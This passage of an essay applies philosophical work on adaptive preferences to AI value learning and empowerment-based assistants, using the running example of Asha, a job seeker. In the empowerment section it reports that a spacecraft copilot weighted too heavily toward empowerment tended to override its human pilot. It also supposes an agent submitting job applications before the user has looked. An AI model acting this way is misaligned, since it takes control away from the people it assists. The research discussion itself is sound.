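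Elster also proposes a simpler condition. If a person wants to do something and knows she is free to do it or not, then necessity cannot have shaped her want. Asha knows the offices would hire her today, so by this condition her preference for local work is not adaptive, though by his other condition it is.

They conflict because Elster thinks of adaptation as reversible. A farm worker who moves to the city may come to prefer it. If he goes back to the farm and soon prefers farming again, he was only getting used to wherever he lived. If he still prefers the city, he probably learned something there. Asha's wish did not come back when the offices opened up, so by this test her change of mind looks like learning, even though she learned only that nobody answered her letters. Elster's broader conclusion that "ethics needs history" is the better guide. On this view, an observer should ask how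 free Asha was when the preference formed as well as how free she is now.

An assistant could collect better evidence by moving Asha between jobs every few months and seeing what she came to prefer. Elster considered a similar policy of letting people try different ways of life. He thought that people who spent every second year of their childhood in the countryside would know more about both ways of life but have less character, or "less substance as persons".

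Elster never explained what makes a want autonomous. In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) shows that this makes Elster's objection to sour grapes circular. Elster says that sour grapes are bad because they undermine autonomy, but he treats autonomy as whatever is left after removing sour grapes and similar mechanisms. The fault can't be that the process is unconscious either, since people don't consciously decide to become hungry.

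Colburn defines autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly. A preference fails this standard when it results from covert influence, which works only if the preference's real explanation stays hidden from the person. For example, a cinema might flash single frames of ice cream during a film so that the audience wants some in the interval. People in the audience would give other reasons for wanting it, and if they discovered the trick, they would have to find another reason or disown the desire. Similarly, the fox can't keep believing that the grapes are sour once he realizes that his only reason for believing it is that he can't reach them.

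By contrast, someone who knows her options are limited and deliberately learns to enjoy what she can have is hiding nothing from herself. Elster calls this character planning, and both he and Colburn think it can be compatible with autonomy.

An assistant built on Colburn's account would compare Asha's explanation of her preference with the best outside explanation and tell her how they differ. It might say that she seems to have lost interest in office work after her applications went unanswered. If she replied that she knows this, but likes her neighbors and enjoys being home by four, she would have other reasons for her preference. If the suggestion unsettled her, the influence was probably covert. The approach is attractive because it gives Asha the last word. But the assistant would be guessing about her past, and a plausible but false guess could unsettle a sound preference.

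The approach also misses people who know why they gave up, because nothing about their adaptation is covert. Jayamma may have known that protest was pointless and calmed herself for that reason. Colburn acknowledges in a note that the philosopher David Zimmerman worried about people who consciously get rid of desires because their options are so poor. Colburn also admits that the repair works only for readers who accept this conception of autonomy, which the article defends only briefly.

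### People who never stopped wanting more

Elster and Colburn both look for what went wrong with a preference, but Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, doubts that anything has usually gone wrong. She distinguishes desire, a felt craving, from preference, a disposition to choose one thing over another given adequate information. While dieting, Baber stopped craving cheese, and she now heads for the vegetables by habit. But she would still choose the cheese if it didn't make her gain weight.

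Baber reads Nussbaum's stories in the same way. Jayamma most wanted a better job, but failing that, she preferred doing her present job calmly to doing it angrily. No better job was available, so her calm does not show that she liked carrying bricks. Vasanti most wanted a home without beatings, but she preferred a home with occasional beatings to the street, which is where she thought she would end up if she left her husband. When her own family took her in, contrary to custom, she got what she had preferred all along.

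Using the earlier numbers, suppose Asha still values the office job at 10 and her chance of getting it really is 5 percent. She is right not to apply, even though she still prefers the office job by a wide margin. A review of Serene Khader's book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* notes that Khader, whom Baber criticizes, also warns observers against misreading such cases.

Baber also explains why some choices are better evidence of preferences than others. A shopper choosing a breakfast cereal can see the options and will get whichever box she picks, so we can reasonably assume that her choice reveals her preference. Someone who applies for a job or leaves a marriage doesn't know what she will get, so her choice also depends on how likely she thinks she is to get what she wants. A value learner that treated job applications like cereal purchases would therefore underestimate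 how much people want things they think they can't have.

A learner built on Baber's account would estimate how much Asha would like each job and how likely she thinks she is to get it. It would rank the jobs by the first estimate, then look for ways to improve her real chances. Besides her choices, it would need to know what she believes about her prospects and, ideally, what she did when a better option became available. Baber similarly thinks poor women need money, decent roads, reliable electricity and adequate policing, and she finds it insulting to tell them that their preferences are deformed.

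Baber's reading fits Vasanti and the women near Mahabubnagar well, because they took the better option once they believed they could have it. Her survey evidence supports it less clearly. In Nigeria, the share of women who said it was all right for a husband to beat his wife fell from 44 percent in 2003 to 21 percent in 2013, and in Benin it fell from 39 to 10 percent over a similar period. Baber suggests that many of the women who approved were reporting the local rules because they had never heard of any others. The fall could equally mean that women changed their minds. Schooling and household wealth were the most consistent predictors of rejecting wife-beating, and both can give a woman more power and safety as well as more information.

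Baber accepts that preferences do sometimes adapt. During a 1973 bank robbery in Stockholm, hostages became attached to their captors and did not jump at the chance to escape, and one begged the prime minister to let her leave with the robbers. Baber argues that such changes are probably rare among deprived women too, but her evidence comes mostly from the same few stories that Nussbaum told. She also says that people may not take a new opportunity immediately, because experience has taught them to doubt it. This is reasonable, but it makes her claim hard to refute, because she can say that a woman who takes the opportunity preferred it all along and that one who doesn't may not believe in it yet.

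### A learner that expects mistakes

AI researchers can build much of this into an assistance game. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* notes that researchers have extended the basic game to people who choose imperfectly and to people who don't know their own preferences.

Suppose the assistant begins by thinking it 70 percent likely that Asha is content with local work and 30 percent likely that she wants an office job but wrongly believes she needs a certificate. Both hypotheses predict that she won't apply, so two years without an application hardly change these figures. The assistant then tells her, correctly, that she doesn't need a certificate. Say that a contented Asha would apply after hearing this 5 percent of the time, and a misinformed one 60 percent of the time. If she applies, the probability that she was misinformed rises from 30 to about 84 percent:

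(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.05) ≈ 0.84

This is a good answer to the complaint that value learners must take behavior at face value. A machine that allows for Asha being mistaken has a reason to give her information and see how she responds. If it assumed she already knew her options, it would keep showing her local jobs.

But designers still have to specify what counts as an error. They would probably treat Asha's belief about the certificate as a mistake and her wish to be home by four as a preference. Her fear of rejection is harder to classify. Harsanyi would discount it if it prevented her from thinking clearly, but wanting to avoid humiliation is also an ordinary preference. The slides for Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* describe every technical choice in preference learning as a value choice, including when to override what people say they want.

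The extended games also need something for the person to be wrong about. Someone who doesn't yet know whether she likes office work can find out by trying it, and a machine can help her. If Asha wanted the work at twenty and doesn't want it now, she may be right about her preferences both times. Modeling ignorance and error would not tell the machine which of the two to serve. (Whether her behavior could even show that such a change had happened is a separate problem.)

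### Values built into the procedures

Nussbaum argues that these attempts to do without a list rely on some of the same values that she puts on hers. Her objection to Harsanyi and Brandt goes roughly like this:

1. Facts and logic alone do not favor equality. A woman who has learned to defer to her husband can take in every relevant fact and still defer to him.
2. The procedures therefore reach egalitarian results only if people also deliberate under good conditions, such as freedom from fear and equal standing with others.
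3. To choose these conditions over others is to make a moral judgment. Someone who valued obedience might put more trust in what a wife decides when her husband is in the room.
4. So the procedures depend on views about what people are owed, and it would be more honest to state and defend those views openly.

Harsanyi's essay partly supports her. He admits that sadism, envy, resentment and malice may be a person's true preferences by his definition, but excludes them because he thinks utilitarian morality rests on goodwill toward others. Brandt calls his procedure value-free but rules out the influence of prestige, rewards and punishments, which are the usual means of keeping people in subordinate positions.

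Nussbaum challenges Elster by comparing a resigned serf with a short person who once hoped to play basketball. Suppose the would-be player stops growing at five foot four and gradually loses interest in the game, while the serf gradually loses interest in freedom. Each has stopped wanting something he couldn't have, perhaps without noticing, so Elster's conditions give the same result for both. Yet most people would think that the player has adjusted sensibly and that the serf's contentment is a sign of something wrong. Nussbaum explains the difference by saying that the serf is entitled to freedom, while nobody is entitled to be tall. An observer can't discover this by studying how their wants formed. Elster himself looks beyond how wants formed when he discusses industrialization, endorsing Friedrich Engels's remark that the old rural life, however cozy, was "not worthy of human beings".

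Colburn's repair doesn't help with the player and the serf. A player who has persuaded himself that basketball is a silly game is under a covert influence, though few people would see an injustice in it. If the serf remembers exactly why he stopped hoping, the influence on him isn't covert, even though his serfdom is still unjust.

The best reply to Nussbaum is that the procedures do contain values, but this doesn't make them a list of human goods. A doctor testing a child's hearing turns off the radio because noise spoils the test, and she need not think that silence is part of a good life. Similarly, a procedure can exclude fear because frightened people are bad at working out what they want. A woman who reflects without fear may still choose a life of obedience, and anyone following the procedure has to accept her choice, whereas Nussbaum's filter might exclude it.

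This reply saves part of Harsanyi's and Brandt's approach because it justifies correcting false beliefs and discounting panic. Harsanyi's exclusion of malice needs a moral defense, but it concerns how far other people must help a sadist and has little to do with adaptation. The case for equal standing is weaker. People who feel inferior may well keep quiet or think less clearly, but a person can be calm, clear-headed and convinced of her own inferiority. Even if the reply succeeds completely, informing a person's preferences doesn't restore a wish that has faded.

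It helps Elster and Colburn less. They could use a preference's history to judge whether it is the person's own, and a theory of justice to determine what she is owed. The serf and the basketball player would then get the same diagnosis, but only the serf would have a claim to help. This is coherent, but the claim to help would then depend on the theory of justice, whereas Elster wanted it to depend on autonomy. A suspicious history would still be a good reason for an assistant to ask Asha more questions.

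Baber's version is the strongest. She expects that the serf would take freedom, and the player a few more inches, if either were offered, so she doesn't have to say that the serf's preference is deformed and the player's isn't. Both are worse off than they would prefer to be. She acknowledges that preferences don't determine who should get scarce help, and that this requires a separate principle of fairness. When a better option becomes available, an observer can see what the actual person chooses, so Baber has less need to imagine what a fearless and fully informed person would choose.

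Her view does not entirely avoid the problem, because she thinks people need to know about other moral codes, and someone has to decide which codes are relevant. Her view is strongest where people take a better option as soon as they believe it is real. This describes Asha if all she lacks is a bus or the truth about the certificate. But if Asha really no longer wants office work, then by Baber's definition she prefers the local work, and an assistant that ranked jobs by Asha's preferences would keep showing her jobs within walking distance.

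## The case for respecting adapted preferences

If Asha really has stopped wanting office work, an assistant may be right to keep showing her jobs near home. Several philosophers defend conclusions like this. Some doubt that deprivation has distorted such people's wants. Others accept that the wants have changed but see nothing wrong with the change, or think an outsider who corrects it disrespects the person.

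### Bargains made with open eyes

Narayan (2002), in *Minds of Their Own*, criticizes two ways of imagining women in other cultures and thinks most real women fit neither. The "prisoner of patriarchy" follows her community's customs only because someone forces her. The "dupe of patriarchy" believes in those customs completely, so her culture determines what she wants. People who worry about adaptive preferences usually have the dupe in mind.

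Her main example is the Pirzada women, members of a Muslim community in Delhi who wear the burqa. They complain that it makes them faint in hot weather and trip into drains because they can't see properly, and they joke that it makes them look like water buffaloes. They know that seclusion has limited their education, and call themselves "frogs in a well". But many also feel that the burqa is part of who they are. Others find it useful, because they can go out without changing their old clothes, or slip off to the cinema after telling their husbands they are going to the bazaar.

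Narayan calls this "bargaining with patriarchy". Kandiyoti's *Bargaining with Patriarchy* similarly describes women as strategists whose best options depend on the local rules. Polygyny in the sub-Saharan African pattern makes wives insecure but leaves them relatively autonomous in some areas, so different strategies make sense there than in South Asia.

According to Narayan, a woman who decides to veil is choosing a bundle of things, only some of which she wants, and she lacks the power to separate them. Most people's choices are like this to some extent, which makes it hard for a value learner to infer what they want. Suppose that every better-paid job on Asha's app finishes at seven in the evening. Let a be the value she puts on the extra pay and b the value she puts on being home by four. If nothing else matters to her, two years of choosing local work show only that b is greater than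 a. This would be true if she badly wanted more money (a is 4 and b is 5) or if she didn't care about it (a is 0 and b is 1). The assistant could learn which by finding her a well-paid job that finishes at half past three. She would value that job at a + b and her present work at b, so she would switch if she wanted the money at all.

All this assumes that people know what they are giving up. Narayan thinks they often do. She knew women in India who eventually accepted arranged marriages under strong pressure, and she judges that they had a realistic idea of what they were agreeing to. She adds that people may see their situation more clearly where oppression is blatant than where it is subtle. This is plausible, but a visitor will hear more from women who have thought about their bargain than from women to whom no alternative ever occurred. Her argument also applies to Asha only if she is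 bargaining, for instance by putting up with low pay so that she can be home by four, and not if her old wish has faded.

Narayan's other argument is about coercion, and it doesn't depend on how clearly people understand their situation. She proposes a "thin" test of autonomy. A person's choice deserves protection from state coercion if she is a normal adult without serious cognitive or emotional impairments and nobody literally forced her to make it. Her choice can pass this test even if she was under heavy social pressure and had only one morally acceptable option. Narayan fears that stricter tests would give governments an excuse to override women for their own good. She asks readers to imagine police officers chasing women who wear makeup and manhandling them while scrubbing their faces. She argues that forcing women to unveil exposes them to the same surveillance and terror as forcing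 them to veil.

Asha easily passes the thin test, so nobody should hide the local jobs from her to push her into an office. But an assistant can add a bookkeeping job to her list without coercing her. Narayan herself favors wider access to education and employment, because it increases women's options without taking any away.

### Giving up what cannot be had

Bruckner (2009), in *In defense of adaptive preferences*, argues that many preferences other philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth acting on. He distinguishes these from irrational ones by whether the person would endorse the preference after examining it, regardless of how she acquired it.

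In *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, Breakey describes Amy, whose parents forced her to practice tennis as a child because they hoped to make a fortune from her talent. She is now free of them and still loves the game. Stopping her from playing would harm her, even though her love of tennis began in exploitation.

Asha would probably endorse her preference too. She likes her neighbors, she is home by four, and she no longer waits for letters that don't come. But she would be judging her preference by her current values, which the same years of disappointment may have shaped. Nussbaum's deferential wife might endorse her deference in the same way. Bruckner could reply that everybody reflects with the values they have, including the philosopher who disapproves of the wife. That seems right, but it means his test can only detect preferences that clash with the rest of a person's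 outlook, not a problem that runs through the whole outlook.

Breakey goes further and argues that adapting is often wise. The Stoics and Epicureans of ancient Greece and Rome thought happiness depends largely on having wants one can satisfy. A person who wants what she can't get will be disappointed and worry about things outside her control. The wanting may also be unpleasant, and it takes time and effort away from her other aims. Breakey calls it Hellenistic adaptation when someone stops wanting a thing because wanting it was making her unhappy. Elster thought such changes could be autonomous when people made them deliberately, but that people rarely did so. Breakey thinks a modest effort may be enough, such as burning an old lover's photographs or telling oneself to grow up.

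He distinguishes this from four other changes that writers often run together with it. Asha's case could take any of the five forms:

| Change | What has happened to Asha | If an office offered her a job |
|---|---|---|
| Moral condemnation | She wants office work but believes that wanting it is wrong | She would refuse on principle |
| Resignation | She wants it but thinks that nothing she does will help, or that her wants don't count | She might not respond |
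| Hellenistic adaptation | Wanting it made her unhappy, so she stopped | She would feel little interest |
| Sour grapes | She couldn't get it, so she decided that it is bad work for anyone | She would refuse, and might warn her daughter off it |
| Habitual disparagement | She dwells on its faults, but the wish survives underneath | She would probably accept |

Breakey argues that Sen's and Nussbaum's examples are mostly cases of resignation or moral condemnation. Vasanti, for instance, never wanted the beatings, so she had no preference to correct. But she had learned false beliefs about what women must put up with, which a reformer could argue against. Breakey also suggests that resignation might help identify basic needs. If people can adapt to having no car but sink into helplessness when they have no control over their lives, then control is probably a basic need.

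Breakey's defense works only if what the person wanted really is out of reach. He discusses the Stoic philosopher Epictetus's remark about girls of fourteen who notice that men value them only for pleasure, and so put all their hopes into adorning themselves. Breakey thinks these girls may have adapted badly, because they don't know what other kinds of happiness are open to them. Asha's change of heart was reasonable while the offices ignored her, but they would hire her now, so her original reason no longer applies. She may still have a good reason not to revive the wish, because she is content and might be disappointed again. Breakey's argument therefore supports making sure she knows the facts and letting her decide.

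The Stoics also valued adaptation as a kind of freedom. Epictetus warned that anyone who can grant or withhold what you want is your master. By giving up on bookkeeping, Asha escaped the power of offices that ignored her letters, but she also relieved them of pressure to respond because she stopped asking them for anything.

Breakey accepts that Asha's preference is a good reason for deciding what happens to her, but a poor one for deciding what opportunities other people get. Giving up was wise in her position, but that is little evidence about what is wise for someone in a different one. Many recommendation systems ignore this limit, because they predict what one user wants from what similar users chose. Suppose women in Asha's neighborhood rarely apply for office work, so the app stops showing office jobs to a twenty-year-old who has just moved there. The app would be using Asha's adaptation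 to decide someone else's chances, which the case for respecting her preference does not support.

### Who decides that a life is going badly

Disabled people often report being as satisfied with their lives as other people, and sometimes more so. Begon, in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, notes that people without disabilities find this so surprising that it has acquired the name "disability paradox". Many disabled people also refuse cures and march in Disability Pride parades. An outsider can explain all this away by saying that they have adapted to a misfortune. (How far they do adapt is a matter for measurement.)

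The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes thinks this explanation assumes what it needs to prove. Barnes (2009), in *Disability, Minority, and Difference*, develops an account on which disability is in no way "sub-optimal", although having one may still be a harm in a restricted sense. Her objection to the adaptive explanation runs roughly like this:

1. Sen and Nussbaum don't object to every preference that responds to limited options. They object when a person settles for something worse.
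2. So an observer who dismisses a deaf woman's contentment as adaptive must already believe that being deaf is worse than hearing.
3. Whether it is worse is the question in dispute, and what deaf people say about their lives is some of the best evidence on it.
4. The observer has therefore used the conclusion to throw out the evidence against it.

If an observer says it is common sense that disability makes life worse, Barnes's reply is that most people in the 1950s thought the same about being gay (quoted in Marsh, 2019, *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ... " Reasoning?*). In *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu*, she complains that two of her critics neglect the special problems of knowledge in philosophical discussions of disability.

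The objection is strongest when outsiders have no independent reason to think the condition is bad. It is much weaker when they do, as with the malnutrition near Mahabubnagar. Asha's case is somewhere in between. Higher pay would help her with almost anything she might want, which is a good independent reason to think low pay is worse for her. It is much less clear that keeping accounts is a better way to spend the day than serving in a shop three streets from home, though a designer who has always worked in an office may assume so. Barnes's argument therefore gives more support to Asha's preference between the two kinds of work than to her acceptance of low pay.

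Begon shares Barnes's worry about silencing people, but she also worries that if everyone takes contentment at face value, mistreatment may go unnoticed because "no one complains". She proposes asking what a preference is being used for, since a person may be an excellent judge of her own well-being but a poor guide to what society owes her. Begon's example is a woman who chooses genital cutting because she needs to be married to have money and social standing. Her choice may be perfectly rational, but it doesn't show that the arrangement is just. The fault lies in her circumstances, so criticizing the arrangement doesn't imply that she reasons badly.

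Begon adds that reliability also depends on how an observer learns about the preference. Someone's choices and apparent satisfaction may mislead even when her answers about what she would want in other circumstances are reliable. An assistant could therefore ask Asha what work she would choose if the offices had answered her letters. She might not know, but her answer could reveal something that two years of clicks can't.

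The philosopher Dale Dorsey argued in 2017 that the focus on adaptation is a mistake. He takes no position on whether the usual examples are troubling, but argues that if they are, the reason can't be that the preferences are adaptive. Suppose Asha has a neighbor, Meera, who never wanted an office job, and who does the same work for the same pay and is just as content. If the pay is too low for Asha to live well, it is too low for Meera. If Asha would be better off knowing more about other jobs, Meera probably would be too. The fact that Asha adapted doesn't seem to add a separate problem.

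This view would be convenient for designers. The assistant can't tell from Asha's log whether her choices reflect taste or adaptation, but it wouldn't need to, since it could look directly at how each woman's life is going. Asha's history might still be useful as evidence. It suggests that local offices have been ignoring applicants like her, and that she has a wish that might come back. Nothing in Meera's past suggests either. Dorsey could accept this, because a person's history can be evidence of a problem without being what makes it a problem.

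### Two kinds of respect

Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, accepts that Nussbaum's focus on capabilities shows people what Terlazzo calls primary recognition respect, because it lets them live by their own convictions. Terlazzo argues that people are also owed secondary recognition respect, which means treating them as authorities on their own good. A government that officially declares some citizens wrong about what makes their own lives worth living withholds this second kind of respect, even if it forces nobody to do anything.

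Terlazzo explains the difference with two American documents. The Constitution gives each state two senators. A citizen can think this is a bad rule without the government telling her that her deepest beliefs are false. The Declaration of Independence calls it a self-evident truth that all men are created equal, and so divides people into those who have grasped the truth and those who haven't. Terlazzo thinks Nussbaum's list is closer to the Declaration whenever Nussbaum presents it as an account of what makes a life fully human. Citizens who disagree with it may then find it harder to believe that their own plans are worth pursuing.

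Nussbaum later presented the list as a set of political principles that people with very different views of life could all accept. Terlazzo argues that she never revised her treatment of adaptive preferences to fit this change. Part of the argument concerns what it takes to have a capability, which for Nussbaum requires inner readiness as well as outside opportunity. Terlazzo describes someone raised to think only of her own interests, who may be unable to care about others because she sees no value in it. If having a capability often means valuing it, then a person who rejects an item on the list may never count as having had a free choice about it. Terlazzo presents this as a reconstruction of Nussbaum's view, since Nussbaum doesn't say it herself. It fits caring for others better than it fits literacy, since many people can read well but see no value in books.

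Terlazzo has a better argument, about people who keep their preferences after their circumstances change. Suppose two women believe that girls should not go to school. One went to school herself, and the other's family kept her at home. The second woman later gets an education, thinks the matter over for years and still believes it. If a preference counts as adaptive because of its content and its origin in deprivation, hers will count as adaptive for as long as she holds it, even though the first woman's identical preference never did. Because she was once deprived of schooling, she also loses her standing to disagree with people who think girls should go to school.

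To avoid this, Terlazzo suggests that what adaptive preferences have in common is that people would be very unlikely to want to have them if they reflected carefully in better circumstances. A list like Nussbaum's could still identify common obstacles to that reflection, such as hunger or lack of schooling. But a preference that people kept after reflecting in good conditions would count in full, whatever it was for. If Asha spent five years in a bookkeeping office and then went back to her old jobs, her assistant should accept that she prefers them. Before she has tried office work, though, somebody has to predict what she would want and decide which circumstances count as better.

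The complaint about disrespect depends on who is judging. Terlazzo accepts that individuals may think one another mistaken, but objects when a state officially judges people to be mistaken. A friend can tell Asha that she is wasting her talents. If most employers in a city used a job app that labeled her "low ambition", the label would come close to an official judgment, even though the app is not a government.

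### Keeping the concept and dropping the insult

Serene Khader accepts many of these complaints but thinks that development workers still need some way to talk about people who help to keep themselves deprived. In her 2011 book she therefore defines an inappropriately adaptive preference in terms of basic flourishing, meaning a modest level of well-being that people from different cultures could agree on. Such a preference meets roughly three conditions:

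1. It is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing.
2. She formed it in conditions that were bad for her basic flourishing.
3. She probably wouldn't have formed it in better conditions, and might change it if she had them and thought it over.

This definition does not mention any defect in reasoning or autonomy, so a woman can have an inappropriately adaptive preference and still be as capable of running her life as the official who is worried about her. Begon reports another advantage, that Khader avoids casting suspicion on preferences nobody has a public reason to question. Many people have never examined their taste in music, for example, and governments have no need to investigate it.

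Khader also thinks that few people have had all their values distorted. A woman may believe that she deserves less food than her husband and still insist on fair treatment at the market. Or her values may not be distorted at all, and she may be making a trade-off that looks like self-neglect from outside. For example, a woman may eat last and least because she depends on her in-laws for a home, which she needs more than the extra food. A course in self-esteem wouldn't address her problem, but an income of her own might let her have both. In an essay for The Philosopher, Khader criticizes familiar stories in which poverty and culture leave women in the global South unable to make decisions about their own lives.

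Khader calls her method deliberative perfectionism. It is perfectionist because it starts from a view of what is good for people, and deliberative because those people help decide what that means for them. The review of *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* explains that Khader wants public institutions to intervene, but in ways that respect people's agency and culture and serve their own deeply held desires to flourish. An official who suspects that a woman's preference is adaptive therefore has a reason to talk with her, but isn't entitled to overrule her. She may explain a trade-off that the official had missed, or persuade him that his idea of flourishing is too narrow.

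Asha's preference for working near home may not count as adaptive under Khader's definition. If she can eat properly, pay the rent and see a doctor when she is ill, the preference is consistent with basic flourishing, and it makes no difference that her ambition faded after repeated rejections. But if she is skipping meals to pay the rent, someone has good reason to ask why she doesn't apply for better-paid work.

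Terlazzo considers Khader's account otherwise excellent but objects to its perfectionism, because an institution that begins with a view of the good may still treat dissenters as mistaken. The conversations partly answer this objection, since the institution can lose the argument, but somebody still chose its starting view beforehand. However, it is hard to see how an institution could do without one. If officials had no idea what a minimally decent life requires, they would have no more reason to ask about Asha's skipped meals than about a rich man's diet.

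### Deference, questions and better offers

An assistant built this way would defer to Asha about her own working life. It would keep local jobs easy for her to find because she wants them. It would not use her choices to narrow what it shows other people.

It would also ask questions, such as why she passed over a job. She might say that the hours were wrong, which the assistant couldn't have learned from seeing her scroll past. To follow Khader, it would have to accept her answer. If Asha replies that she knows about the office jobs and doesn't want one, an assistant that asks again every Monday hasn't respected her reply. It would also be better to ask all users such questions, because asking only the poorer ones whether they really mean what they choose would bring back the insult that Khader wants to avoid.

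The assistant would then look for better offers. Narayan's bundles and Khader's trade-offs both suggest looking for jobs that separate the parts of the bundle, such as an office job with short hours, or bookkeeping that Asha could do from home. If she isn't interested, she loses only a moment's attention. It is harder to say how sure the assistant should be before it does anything more forceful.

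This approach is weakest when a person doesn't know what she could have. Baber describes a student who signs up for Spanish but would have chosen Sanskrit if she had heard of it. She isn't resigned to Spanish, and Sanskrit might never come up in a friendly conversation about her choice. Before the government program arrived, the women near Mahabubnagar were similarly unaware that they were malnourished. An assistant that waited for them to ask for a health visitor might have waited for years.

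Offering new options can help such people where deferring to their preferences can't, but somebody has to decide what to offer. There may be ten thousand openings in Asha's city and room for ten on her screen. If the assistant picks the ones most like her past choices, she will never see anything new. If it picks at random, most of what she sees will be useless. To do better, it needs some idea, from outside her record, of what would improve her life, such as higher pay, safer work or more control over her hours. Khader can supply one, because she begins with basic flourishing, and Terlazzo would let a list like Nussbaum's suggest where to look. A designer who relies only on Asha's endorsement has no such guide, because Asha can't endorse or reject a job she hasn't seen.

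## Protecting people's options instead of inferring their wants

An assistant with room for ten jobs on Asha's screen could look for the selection that would let her do the most, instead of trying to work out which jobs she wants. Some AI researchers think assistants in general should work this way, opening up possibilities for people and leaving them to choose. An assistant that never estimates anyone's wants can't mistake resignation for contentment. Sen and Nussbaum similarly turned from wants to capabilities, but a program also has to express what a person can do as a number.

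The proposal is partly a reaction to assistants built to please their users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, warns that training systems for short-term satisfaction may undermine users' long-term empowerment. The essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* describes a friendly AI as one that seeks only to empower others.

### Counting outcomes in bits

The usual measure, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005, is called empowerment. It is the largest amount of information that a person's actions can carry about what happens later. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, write it like this for a person in situation s, whose actions A lead to a later state S:

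E(s) = max I(A; S | s), where I(A; S | s) = H(S | s) − H(S | A, s)

H is uncertainty measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The first term is an observer's uncertainty about the later state before learning what the person did, and the second is the uncertainty that remains after learning it. The maximum is taken over every way of spreading probability across the person's possible actions.

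Suppose two jobs are open to Asha and she gets whichever she applies for. If she picks each with probability 1/2, the observer starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about which job she will get and has none left after learning her choice, so her empowerment is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. With eight such jobs, each picked with probability 1/8, her empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits, since each doubling of the number of outcomes adds one bit.

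These figures hold only if she always gets the job she chooses. If a clerk gives her the wrong one of two jobs one time in ten, the observer who learns her choice still has about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about which job she will get, and her empowerment falls to 0.53 bits. If she gets one of the two jobs at random whatever she does, her empowerment is zero.

This calculation does not depend on Asha's wants. The equal probabilities are used only to find the maximum, so she has 3 bits of empowerment even if she would never take seven of the eight jobs. Empowerment therefore distinguishes a person who is fasting but could eat from one who is starving for lack of food.

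### From clearing a path to finishing code

Du and colleagues were the first to test the idea with real people. They illustrate it with a robot that controls four doors. Door A is too small for the person to get through, and door D leads to the same place as door C. A robot that tries to guess where the person is going may open B when she wants C. A robot that maximizes her empowerment opens both B and C. Also opening A or D would not increase her empowerment.

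In their first experiment, a simulated person was boxed in by heavy blocks, and an assistant could move the blocks but didn't know her goal. With blocks on all four sides, an assistant that inferred her goal from two candidates succeeded in all 100 trials when the true goal was one of the two, but in only 55 percent when it wasn't. The empowerment assistant always succeeded, though the person needed 4.8 steps on average instead of 2.57. Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on top of the real goal. The person then stood beside it and waited, which gave the assistant no reason to change its guess. Asha's silence about office jobs could similarly give a value learner no reason to revise its guess about what she wants.

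They also asked 20 volunteers to land a simulated spacecraft with an AI copilot. The success rate rose from 17 to 33 percent when the copilot's training included a rough stand-in for empowerment. But when the researchers gave the stand-in too much weight, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover.

Empowerment is hard to compute in complicated settings. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) therefore replaced it with "effective empowerment", which calculates the information from the person's actual behavior instead of the best possible behavior. They tested it with simulated cooks in the video game Overcooked. In one cramped kitchen, the cook and assistant together scored 91 with this method, 39 when the assistant inferred rewards and 69 when it acted at random.

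The change makes the method practical, but it also makes the measure depend on adapted behavior again. If Asha has eight jobs open to her and applies equally often to two of them, her empowerment is 3 bits but her effective empowerment is 1. If she always applies to the same job, her effective empowerment is zero, and six new office jobs that she ignores would not raise it. Myers and colleagues see the change as an advantage, because the assistant helps people reach the states they want instead of every state. They also prove that, under certain conditions, raising effective empowerment guarantees people a minimum level of success with their goals on average. One condition is that goals are spread evenly over all possible states, but adapted wants cluster around what people could already get.

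*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models that help people write code. The assistant fills in text that a model can easily predict and stops where the programmer has a decision to make. In a study with 18 people, 78 percent said they would rather use it than an ordinary assistant, although it made fewer suggestions (about 208 per person instead of 333). All the tasks were competition puzzles, so it is unclear how well the result applies to ordinary programming.

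Ellis and colleagues suggest that future agents could carry out a person's predictable actions automatically. This is convenient for boilerplate code, but Asha's applications to nearby shops are also very predictable. An agent might submit them before she has looked at anything else.

### An objective based on human power

The most developed proposal comes from Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and the independent researcher Ram Potham. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, count goals that a person could reach. A goal is a set of outcomes that someone might want, such as having an office job by June. Their system doesn't know anyone's actual goals or try to infer them. For each possible goal, it estimates the probability V that the person would reach it if she had it. Her power in bits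 is then

W = log₂ (V₁^ζ + V₂^ζ + V₃^ζ + …)

The parameter ζ is greater than 1. Heitzig and Potham set it to 2, which squares the probabilities and so favors reliable options. Someone who can reach either of two goals with certainty still has 1 bit of power, and someone who can reach any of eight still has 3 bits. If someone could reach each of four goals only half the time, the sum would be 4 × (1/2)² = 1, which gives 0 bits.

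To estimate V, the system needs a model of how people behave when they have a given goal, including their habits, their mistakes and what they expect of others. For example, if Asha wrongly believes she needs a certificate to get an office job, the model should predict that she wouldn't apply even if she wanted the job, so her chance of getting one is low. The system can raise her power by telling her she doesn't need the certificate.

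People's mistakes are also a reason for the system to keep menus short. Heitzig and Potham calculate that the best number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably a person picks the option that suits her goal. If β is 2.4 and ζ is 2, this comes to ten, which happens to fit Asha's screen. A longer list would give Asha more possibilities but make her more likely to miss the right one. The formula doesn't determine which jobs to show her.

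The system then combines everyone's power, now and in the future, and favors actions that increase the total. It doesn't always take the highest-scoring action, because the measure probably misses some aspects of power, and maximizing it could damage them.

Heitzig and Potham tested this in a small simulated grid where a locked door separated a person from her destination. The robot treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way, although nobody had rewarded it for any of these steps. But the grid had only one person, so the simulation couldn't test how the system would divide power between people.

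### Why inequality lowers the score

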